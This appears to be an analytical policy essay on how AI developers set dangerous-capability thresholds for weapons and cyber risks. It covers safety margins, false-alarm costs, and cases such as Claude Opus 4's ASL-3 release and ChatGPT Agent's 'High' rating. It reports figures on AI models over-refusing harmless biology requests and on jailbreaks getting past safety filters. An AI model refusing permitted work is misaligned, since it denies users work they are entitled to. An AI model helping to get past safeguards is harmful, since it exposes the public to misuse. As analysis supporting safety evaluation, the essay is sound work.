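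Anthropic's clearest threshold below expert level was for AI research. In March 2025 the company separated two levels, full automation of an entry-level researcher's work and a dramatic acceleration of progress. It then used the lower level to assess the higher risk, arguing that if Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace junior researchers, the risk that it would automate any kind of research was very low.

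By then, however, the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Even if those 16 had been a random sample and had all said the model couldn't do the job, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed.

The July 2026 version of the policy has no entry-level threshold. The remaining threshold is crossed if models replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. Anthropic adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards might make sense, which is an argument for the kind of entry-level threshold it removed.

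Rule-out and rule-in scores have also become less important under the 2026 policy, which relies more on overall judgements of risk, according to *Section 2*, the online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's 2026 policy defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in words. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind a team that already has millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading programmes but lacks these specialists, who might number only in the hundreds.

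CB-1 can be below expert level, since a model can help someone significantly without bringing them up to an expert's standard. CB-2 is at the top of the expert scale. For CB-2, Anthropic compares the model with a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. Jackson and colleagues criticise most other companies for comparing new models with whatever is already available, which invites "ratcheting". Fixing the year of comparison prevents this, and would improve a numerical rule as well.

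Anthropic placed all the leading models it assessed between June and September 2026 between the two thresholds: Claude Mythos 5 in June, Claude Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", Mythos 5.1 in September. The range is wide, since it includes any model that makes a team of trained biologists much more dangerous but can't replace a world-leading specialist.

Deciding whether a model exceeds CB-2 also has less effect than the threshold's high position on the scale suggests. For a model above it, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 and would extend them to more kinds of use. It also plans to give policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to the worst threats. It recommends that the whole industry adopt much tighter security, roughly enough to stop standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, but doesn't commit to meeting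 that standard on its own.

Anthropic has been more cautious than its findings on CB-2 required. It adds extra biology safeguards to Claude Fable, the generally available version of its strongest model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November release, with the less restricted Mythos version open only to organisations that apply for access. These decisions are reassuring, but outsiders can't use the thresholds to predict the next one.

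Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2 in May 2026 to match the intended threat more closely. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the main concern can reasonably be models replacing scarce specialists, but worries that the new definition leaves out other routes to a novel weapon. He expects AI companies to rewrite or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it hasn't. He would rather they kept to the threshold even when doing so has drawbacks, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons for an exception.

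MCNAIR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 but found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check it before release. MCNAIR also knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since late May 2026.

### Alert thresholds and expert-level lines

Google DeepMind's policy sets "alert thresholds" below its "critical capability levels", the levels at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. A score above an alert threshold means that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and the company sped up its work on safeguards in response.

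Because an alert threshold has this purpose, a developer can calculate where to put it. If scores rise by 2 points a month and tests are six months apart, the alert has to be at least 12 points below the critical level. If scores rise twice as fast, the distance has to be 24 points or the tests have to be three months apart. A threshold set at the halfway point would be the right distance only by coincidence. The calculation requires a score that corresponds to the critical level, but Google's definition for cyberattacks doesn't include one. As Jackson and colleagues quote it, a model reaches that level when it gives "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm on a severe scale.

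Amazon has a stopping threshold at expert-level help. A model reaches it for weapons if it can interactively instruct a non-expert at an expert's level and this provides material uplift over other available tools. Requiring both avoids treating expert-sounding advice as dangerous in itself, which would have been a mistake with the chemical plans in the study by Gupta and colleagues.

A model meets Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks if it enables a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field, to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Microsoft and OpenAI each have two tiers, but neither defines the lower tier as a fraction of the upper one. OpenAI places a model in the "high" tier if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way a model can reach the "critical" tier is by being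 able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

These policies depend heavily on words such as "material" and "meaningful". Jackson and colleagues warn that companies can interpret such words differently as models improve, until the threshold no longer triggers anything. The halfway rule has an advantage here because a number is harder to reinterpret. But a company could still shift a numerical threshold by changing the test or the experts, so it would have to commit to both in advance.

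### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a margin. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and apply them with a "safety margin" appropriate to the risk. The margin must allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples include abilities that improve after testing, poor elicitation and users who get around the safeguards.

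These are largely the reasons Raman and colleagues give for their own margin, but the Code contains no figure and doesn't measure the margin from expert performance. A company could presumably comply with a halfway threshold, a confidence bound or an adjustable buffer like Google DeepMind's, if it could justify the choice. An expert-level threshold with no allowance for error would be hard to defend unless the company showed that danger begins well above that level.

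Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, requires a safety margin. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers choose the thresholds, which can be at expert level or higher, and may use several tiers but don't have to. Jackson and colleagues overstate the law when they describe it as requiring measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards. New York's law also relies on safety plans that developers write themselves.

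### Warning levels for specific bottlenecks

A proposal from June 2026 would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, because even honest evaluators will tend to find that a model is below CB-2. A company can conclude that a model has crossed CB-2 only if it has evidence that the model can support nearly the whole process of developing a weapon, which nobody can ethically test from start to finish. One missing or uncertain step is enough for the company to conclude that the model is still below the threshold.

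Each warning level would cover one bottleneck and have a trigger that a company can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how much a person has to correct the model's work. The company would decide in advance which protections to add when each trigger is met. If it then didn't act, it would have to justify that decision, whereas at present others have to show that it should act. The proposal leaves the specific levels to people with more expertise.

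Bottlenecks can matter more than an average score. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and novices succeed 90 percent of the time at four of them but only 5 percent at the last. Their average is 73 percent, but their chance of completing the project is about 3 percent. A model that raises their success rate on the last step to 50 percent increases that chance to 33 percent, but raises the average only to 82 percent. If experts succeed 95 percent of the time at every step, a threshold halfway between the novice and expert averages is 84 percent. The model would fall below that threshold even though it makes novices ten times as likely to complete the project.

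Raman and colleagues' rule would catch this model because it applies to each step. On the last step, the midpoint between 5 and 95 percent is 50 percent, which the model reaches. Bottleneck levels also apply to each step, but a company could use them as alarms and set each one based on what it knows about that step.

Adding triggers also makes false alarms more likely. If each of ten independent triggers has a 5 percent chance of going off for a harmless model, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will. That may be tolerable if a trigger only leads to extra testing, but much less so if a single trigger can block a release. The company also has to know which steps are the bottlenecks, and the virologists' poor forecasts for the Active Site trial show how easily people can misjudge that.

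### Probabilities instead of a line

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing pass-or-fail thresholds for cyberattacks with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram that assigns probabilities to the possible states of each factor in a risk, such as a model's ability or the strength of defences, and links the factors to show how a change in one affects the others. Evaluators can combine test results, incident data and expert opinion in the network.

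A simple case shows how a halfway line could fit in. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model would give attackers serious help. They expect 80 percent of dangerous models to cross a halfway line on a benchmark, but also 30 percent of harmless ones. If the model crosses it, the probability of danger becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.23

or 23 percent. A red team then tests the model. Suppose that, whatever the benchmark result, red teams find serious help in 70 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. If this one finds serious help, the probability rises to about 67 percent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 9 percent, close to where it started. Crossing the halfway line is a reason to call in the red team, but not enough to show that the model is dangerous.

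This is a better use of a weak test than treating one score as conclusive. But nobody has measured how often dangerous and harmless models cross a halfway line, so a developer would have to rely on expert guesses, and a precise result could make those guesses look more certain than they are. Someone must also choose the probability at which a developer must stop. Jackson and colleagues accept that such decision points are necessary. They illustrate the method with a case study of AI-assisted phishing and don't propose a definitive threshold.

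### What experts wanted in 2024

Schuett and colleagues' survey found support for several tiers of capability thresholds, but much less agreement that crossing one should lead to a pause. They invited 379 people; 166 took part and 116 finished. The averages below are on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
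| Capability thresholds should indicate when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| There should be several tiers of capability thresholds | 0.90 |
| Thresholds should be at least partly quantitative | 0.62 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The statement about pausing was among the most divisive in the survey. Support was higher, at 0.83, for pausing when a company can't put adequate safeguards in place. Nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative, so the survey offers only weak support for a numerical rule. Respondents were more concerned about who does the measuring, and their agreement that conflicts of interest can influence the process averaged 1.54.

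None of the survey's 98 statements were about how far below human experts a threshold should be. The closest was that open-weight models should have separate thresholds. This would allow a larger margin where a developer can't undo a mistake. Private-sector respondents tended to disagree with the statement (average −0.42), while the others tended to agree (average 0.52).

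## False alarms and what they cost developers

A low threshold misses fewer dangerous models than a high one, but it also leads developers to add safeguards to more harmless models. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better test reduces both. The best threshold therefore depends on how serious each kind of error is.

### When to act without proof

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given everything the developer knows. C is the cost of a false alarm, mostly safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. M is the loss from a miss, meaning how much worse things go than if the developer had added the safeguards. A developer that takes precautions is wrong with probability 1 − p and then loses C. A developer that takes none is wrong with probability p and then loses M. Precautions are the better choice when

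pM > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C/(C + M)

If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5 percent. Adding them can therefore be right even when the developer thinks the model is very probably harmless.

The same reasoning can compare two thresholds, using invented numbers because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous. A threshold at half of expert performance catches 95 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 30 percent of the others, while a threshold at expert level catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent.

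On average, the halfway line produces 28.5 false alarms and misses 0.25 dangerous models, while the expert-level line produces 4.75 false alarms and misses 2. The halfway line adds 23.75 false alarms and prevents 1.75 misses, so it is better if a miss is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. Most alarms are false at either line, 86 percent at the halfway line and 61 percent at expert level.

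The break-even point changes a lot with the number of dangerous models.

| Dangerous models in 100 | Extra false alarms from the halfway line | Extra dangerous models it catches | How many times a false alarm a miss must cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.75 | 0.35 | 71 |
| 5 | 23.75 | 1.75 | 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 7 | 3 |

If 5 in 100 models are dangerous and a miss is more than 266 times as bad as a false alarm, any threshold is too high, and a developer should protect every model.

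Even if a catastrophe would cost more than 266 times as much as software filters, M may be less than 266 times C, because most dangerous models would not cause a catastrophe and safeguards would not prevent every one. Suppose an unprotected dangerous model raises the chance of a $1 trillion outbreak by 0.1 percentage points, and safeguards would remove half of that increase. The safeguards then prevent an expected loss of $500 million. If they cost $20 million, M is $480 million, or 24 times C, and the halfway line is better, but if they cost $50 million, M is $450 million, or 9 times C, and the expert-level line is better.

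The developer pays for a false alarm, but the public bears most of the loss from a miss. In the $20 million case, the developer should act if the probability of danger is above 4 percent. But if it would bear only 5 percent of the loss that acting would prevent, or $25 million, it would have a financial incentive to wait until the probability reached 80 percent. This is a strong reason not to let companies choose their thresholds alone.

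### Testing, filters, security and delay

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the work involved in extra testing but don't say how much it costs. For ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, OpenAI used 16 red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. Seven specialists also tested the model for three to five hours each, and the research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours looking for ways around the safeguards. This is a small expense for a company that trains leading models. Laboratory trials with novices are much slower and more expensive.

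Filters have become much cheaper to run. Anthropic's first version used language models to check Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but it increased computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic measured the increase in refusals in 5,000 conversations, too few to distinguish it from chance. The newer system adds about 1 percent to computing costs and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests.

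That fall in cost justifies using filters at a lower probability of danger. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on running a model, and filters would prevent an expected loss of $500 million if the model is dangerous. If we count only the cost of computation, the first version would be worth using if the probability of danger was above 4.7 percent, and the newer one if it was above 0.2 percent. At the newer version's cost, it makes sense to filter even a model that has only just reached a low threshold.

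The remaining burden falls mostly on people doing legitimate work close to dangerous subjects. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent never to give detailed, practical help with biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, which can include vaccine work. The agent's filter also errs on the side of blocking. In one test, it caught 84 percent of the content it was meant to catch, but about 35 percent of what it flagged was acceptable. The test used deliberately difficult examples, so these figures don't show how often the filter blocks ordinary requests. The red-teamers also reported 25 cases in which the model seemed too cautious in safe conversations about biology.

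Some users now also wait longer for answers because OpenAI runs additional checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests to its GPT-5.6 models. If an account makes many requests that look risky, the checks can temporarily apply to all its requests, including those on other subjects. The user can switch to a faster but less capable model. With cyber models such as GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI can suspend an entire organisation's access over suspicious activity if the organisation hasn't given each user a separate identifier.

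Tighter security takes up staff time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls against theft of the model's weights. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must get a second person's approval, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At the time, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles. Much of this work is done only once, because the same controls can protect the next model, so a second false alarm should take up much less staff time than the first.

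Delay can cost more than everything else. If a new model would bring in $5 million a day, a month's delay costs $150 million in revenue, some of which the company may recover later. Partial delays cost less. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it held back full access for outside developers because of the cybersecurity risk. A developer can avoid much of the delay by building safeguards before it needs them, which is the main practical argument for an early alarm.

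### Why open-weight developers pay more

Nearly all these safeguards require the developer to run the model on its own servers, so they stop working once the developer publishes the weights. Anthropic's standard for protecting a released model requires red-teamers to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it. In a footnote, the company says this may be "difficult or impossible" if the weights are public.

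If a model crosses a stop line, an open-weight developer may therefore have to withhold the weights entirely. A false alarm would then forfeit the whole value of the open release, including what other companies and researchers would have built with it. The developer could still offer the model through its own service, but people who need to run it privately or modify it would lose most of the benefit.

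A miss also does more harm with an open-weight model, which is why Raman and colleagues want a larger safety margin for such models. The decision rule supports a larger margin only if publishing the weights increases the loss from a miss by a larger factor than the loss from a false alarm. Suppose that for a hosted model the loss from a false alarm (C) is 1 and the loss from a miss (M) is 49, so the developer should act when the probability reaches 2 percent. If publishing the weights makes C ten times as large but only doubles M, the developer should wait until the probability exceeds about 9 percent. If M instead becomes twenty times as large, the developer should act at about 1 percent.

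A twentyfold increase is plausible for a model far ahead of anything already public, since attackers could use it for years without supervision, but it is much less plausible for a model that matches several others whose weights are available.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an example of acting without proof. At the time, the company's policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all its earlier models had the baseline protections of ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 protections if it could give people with basic technical training significant help with weapons, a threshold much like CB-1.

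Preparations began with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic judged it far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 protections to suffice, but it had improved on tasks meant to stand in for weapons work. The company decided to give its next, most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined they were needed. It wanted them ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them.

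Tests of Opus 4 then gave Anthropic more reason for concern. The model was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside red-teamers said its behaviour was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Its result in the planning trial was also close to the limit Anthropic considered acceptable. According to Anthropic's system card, one internal team reported on the model's abilities, another criticised the report, and the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy then made the decision. The report included the highest score from any version of the model saved during training, so that a weak final version would not hide an ability.

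None of this established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy also required stronger protections if it had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. The company therefore released Opus 4 under ASL-3 provisionally and said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold. It kept the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, at ASL-2.

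Anthropic limited the burden by keeping the protections narrow. The filters initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop extended help with a project, not to hide single facts that anyone could look up, and organisations that passed a check could get exemptions from some of the blocking. The filters blocked every harmful answer when the company reran its biology test prompts.

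It is still unclear whether this was a false alarm, since the mid-2025 laboratory trial with novices couldn't rule out danger from more persistent people. The decision was sound either way, because Anthropic had to make it with what it knew in May 2025. The filters added only moderately to computing costs, so even a small chance of serious danger justified them.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) published its own assessment while introducing a new version of its policy. It said it had been able to implement the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at "reasonable costs" to its operations. It also said the policy had led it to develop better filters, and that some other companies had adopted similar filters related to biological weapons.

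The thresholds had been less successful at persuading others. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed one to convince governments and competitors to act as well. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that it was high. An extensive laboratory trial it had supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic could act on its own suspicion, but it had only a weak public case for rules that would bind everyone.

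The decision rule helps explain this. In the example with 100 models, one that crosses the halfway line has a 14 percent chance of being dangerous. That is enough to justify safeguards at a company where they are cheap. A government considering costly rules for a whole industry needs a higher probability, and a competitor may point to the 86 percent chance that the model is harmless. Lowering the threshold makes the problem worse, because more models then cross it on weaker evidence. A halfway rule is therefore more useful for getting a willing company to protect its own models than for persuading a reluctant one.

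Anthropic said it also rewrote the policy because American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and because it thought it might be impossible to meet the standards for its higher safety levels on its own. It cited a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet would defeat their purpose.

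The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company also promised a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. This is more candid than keeping commitments it didn't expect to fulfil, but it also means the company has promised less than before if a future model needs expensive precautions.

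### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. Its policy rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but it applied the rating and the associated safeguards.

OpenAI's reasoning differed from Anthropic's. Opus 4 had made a marked jump, whereas ChatGPT Agent was only somewhat better than models that OpenAI already considered close to the threshold. OpenAI argued that small improvements might each look unimportant but could together take a model over the threshold. This is a good answer to the problem of "ratcheting".

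The test results could have justified either decision. ChatGPT Agent scored below the median expert on short-answer questions about laboratory protocols. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, it scored above the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs but did not beat their consensus answers. SecureBio gave it ten questions that require a thorough literature search, and it answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. Other specialists thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set those people back by months.

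OpenAI also gave novices written quizzes on two biological agents. Average scores with and without ChatGPT Agent were 50.5 and 44.7 percent on one quiz and 36.9 and 37.8 percent on the other, so the model did not have a large effect. But the participants used a version with safeguards, so the result is reassuring about the product OpenAI released but can't show whether the model would have been dangerous without them.

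An OpenAI employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections, according to Fortune (2025). *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as an example for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review, objected that OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the security controls that go with a "High" rating, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim. Any estimate of what the rating cost OpenAI depends on whether it did, because a company spends less on a precaution if it carries out only part of it.

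OpenAI soon gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating, in almost identical words, and by February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models as "High" in biology. It then gave its first "High" rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, again without definitive evidence. Provisional precautions tend to stay in place because each new model is usually more capable than the one that prompted them. A developer should therefore estimate the burden of a false alarm over years of releases, although the burden per model will fall as the safeguards improve.

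### Ignored alarms, abandoned thresholds and fewer tests

If 86 percent of alarms are false, staff may stop taking them seriously. An alarm that goes off for every new model also doesn't help them decide which one to examine more closely. These problems are serious if people have to investigate each alarm, but less so if the alarm turns on a filter, because the filter works whether or not anyone is worried. A company can also set a second, higher alarm for models that need urgent attention, as long as its tests can distinguish them from the rest.

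Repeated false alarms also give a company reason to raise the threshold or drop it. Sometimes that is the right decision, but a company under commercial pressure may make it before it has enough evidence. The company could decide in advance what evidence would justify a change, and publish that evidence when it makes one.

Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite only partly supports this worry. The company kept its ASL-3 safeguards and didn't describe them as a waste. It changed the policy mainly because of what the higher levels would have required. That suggests burdensome precautions put a threshold at more risk than frequent ones, which is a reason to attach less burdensome measures to a low threshold.

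False alarms may do the most harm by discouraging honest measurement. To avoid this, Raman and colleagues would have small gains lead only to further tests and early investment in safeguards. But a halfway threshold could still discourage honest measurement if the gap between novices and experts is narrow or if a company expects most of its models to cross the threshold.

Even without a threshold at half of expert performance, companies may test or report too little to avoid the extra work that a bad result brings, as Epoch AI pointed out. In its 2025 review, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic had reported ten kinds of biological evaluation for Opus 4, but it found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published any. Under a rule that applies only to models with known scores, the most careful company would raise the most alarms.

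Reversing the burden of proof would help. Under the policy Anthropic applied to Opus 4, a model needed stronger protection unless the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. A developer under this kind of policy has to pay for the safeguards if it skips the tests, but may avoid them by running good tests. It would still have a reason to run tests on which its model does badly, so outside evaluators would have to choose or repeat the most important tests.

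### Graduated responses

False alarms do less damage if the developer's first response to them is mild. Anthropic's newer filters work this way. A first check screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger filter. This check takes very little compute because it reuses calculations that the model has already made. Frequent false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

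The same method applies to whole models. Suppose a model that reaches the halfway line in the earlier example only goes to a red team, and the developer adds full safeguards if the red team finds that the model gives serious help. As in the earlier example of combining tests, red teams find such help in 70 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones.

| Response, for 100 models of which 5 are dangerous | Harmless models given full safeguards | Dangerous models missed | Red-team exercises |
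|---|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards at the expert-level line | 4.75 | 2 | 0 |
| Full safeguards at the halfway line | 28.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Red team at the halfway line, then full safeguards if needed | 2.85 | 1.7 | 33 |

The two-stage response produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the expert-level line, but it requires about 33 red-team exercises. If each exercise costs a twentieth as much as a false alarm, the two-stage response costs less overall than the expert-level line, whatever a miss costs. However, the red team wrongly clears 1.4 dangerous models that the halfway line had caught. If a miss costs more than about 17 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should add full safeguards at the halfway line without waiting for the red team.

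Cheap safeguards at the first stage reduce that weakness. Suppose a basic filter costs a tenth as much as the full set of protections and prevents 80 percent of the harm. Applied to every model past the halfway line, it costs the same as 2.85 ordinary false alarms and leaves a loss equal to 1.2 misses. Even without red-teaming, this improves on the two-stage response, and the developer could still red-team the models and add stronger security where necessary. These assumptions are not far-fetched, since filters now add about 1 percent to computing costs at Anthropic.

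Developers can also vary the response by user. OpenAI and Anthropic offer fuller access to vetted organisations, which restores some of the lost benefit to legitimate researchers. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring may affect security professionals while it adjusts its filters, and invites them to apply for access. But vetting takes time and favours established institutions over independent researchers, and an approved user could still misuse the model or lose control of an account.

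Open-weight developers have fewer intermediate steps. They can first offer a model through their own service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later if no serious problem appears. This delays publication but gives them evidence that no test before release can provide. They still have to judge whether publishing the weights is safe, because a model that seemed harmless for six months on a monitored service may be more dangerous once users can retrain it in private.
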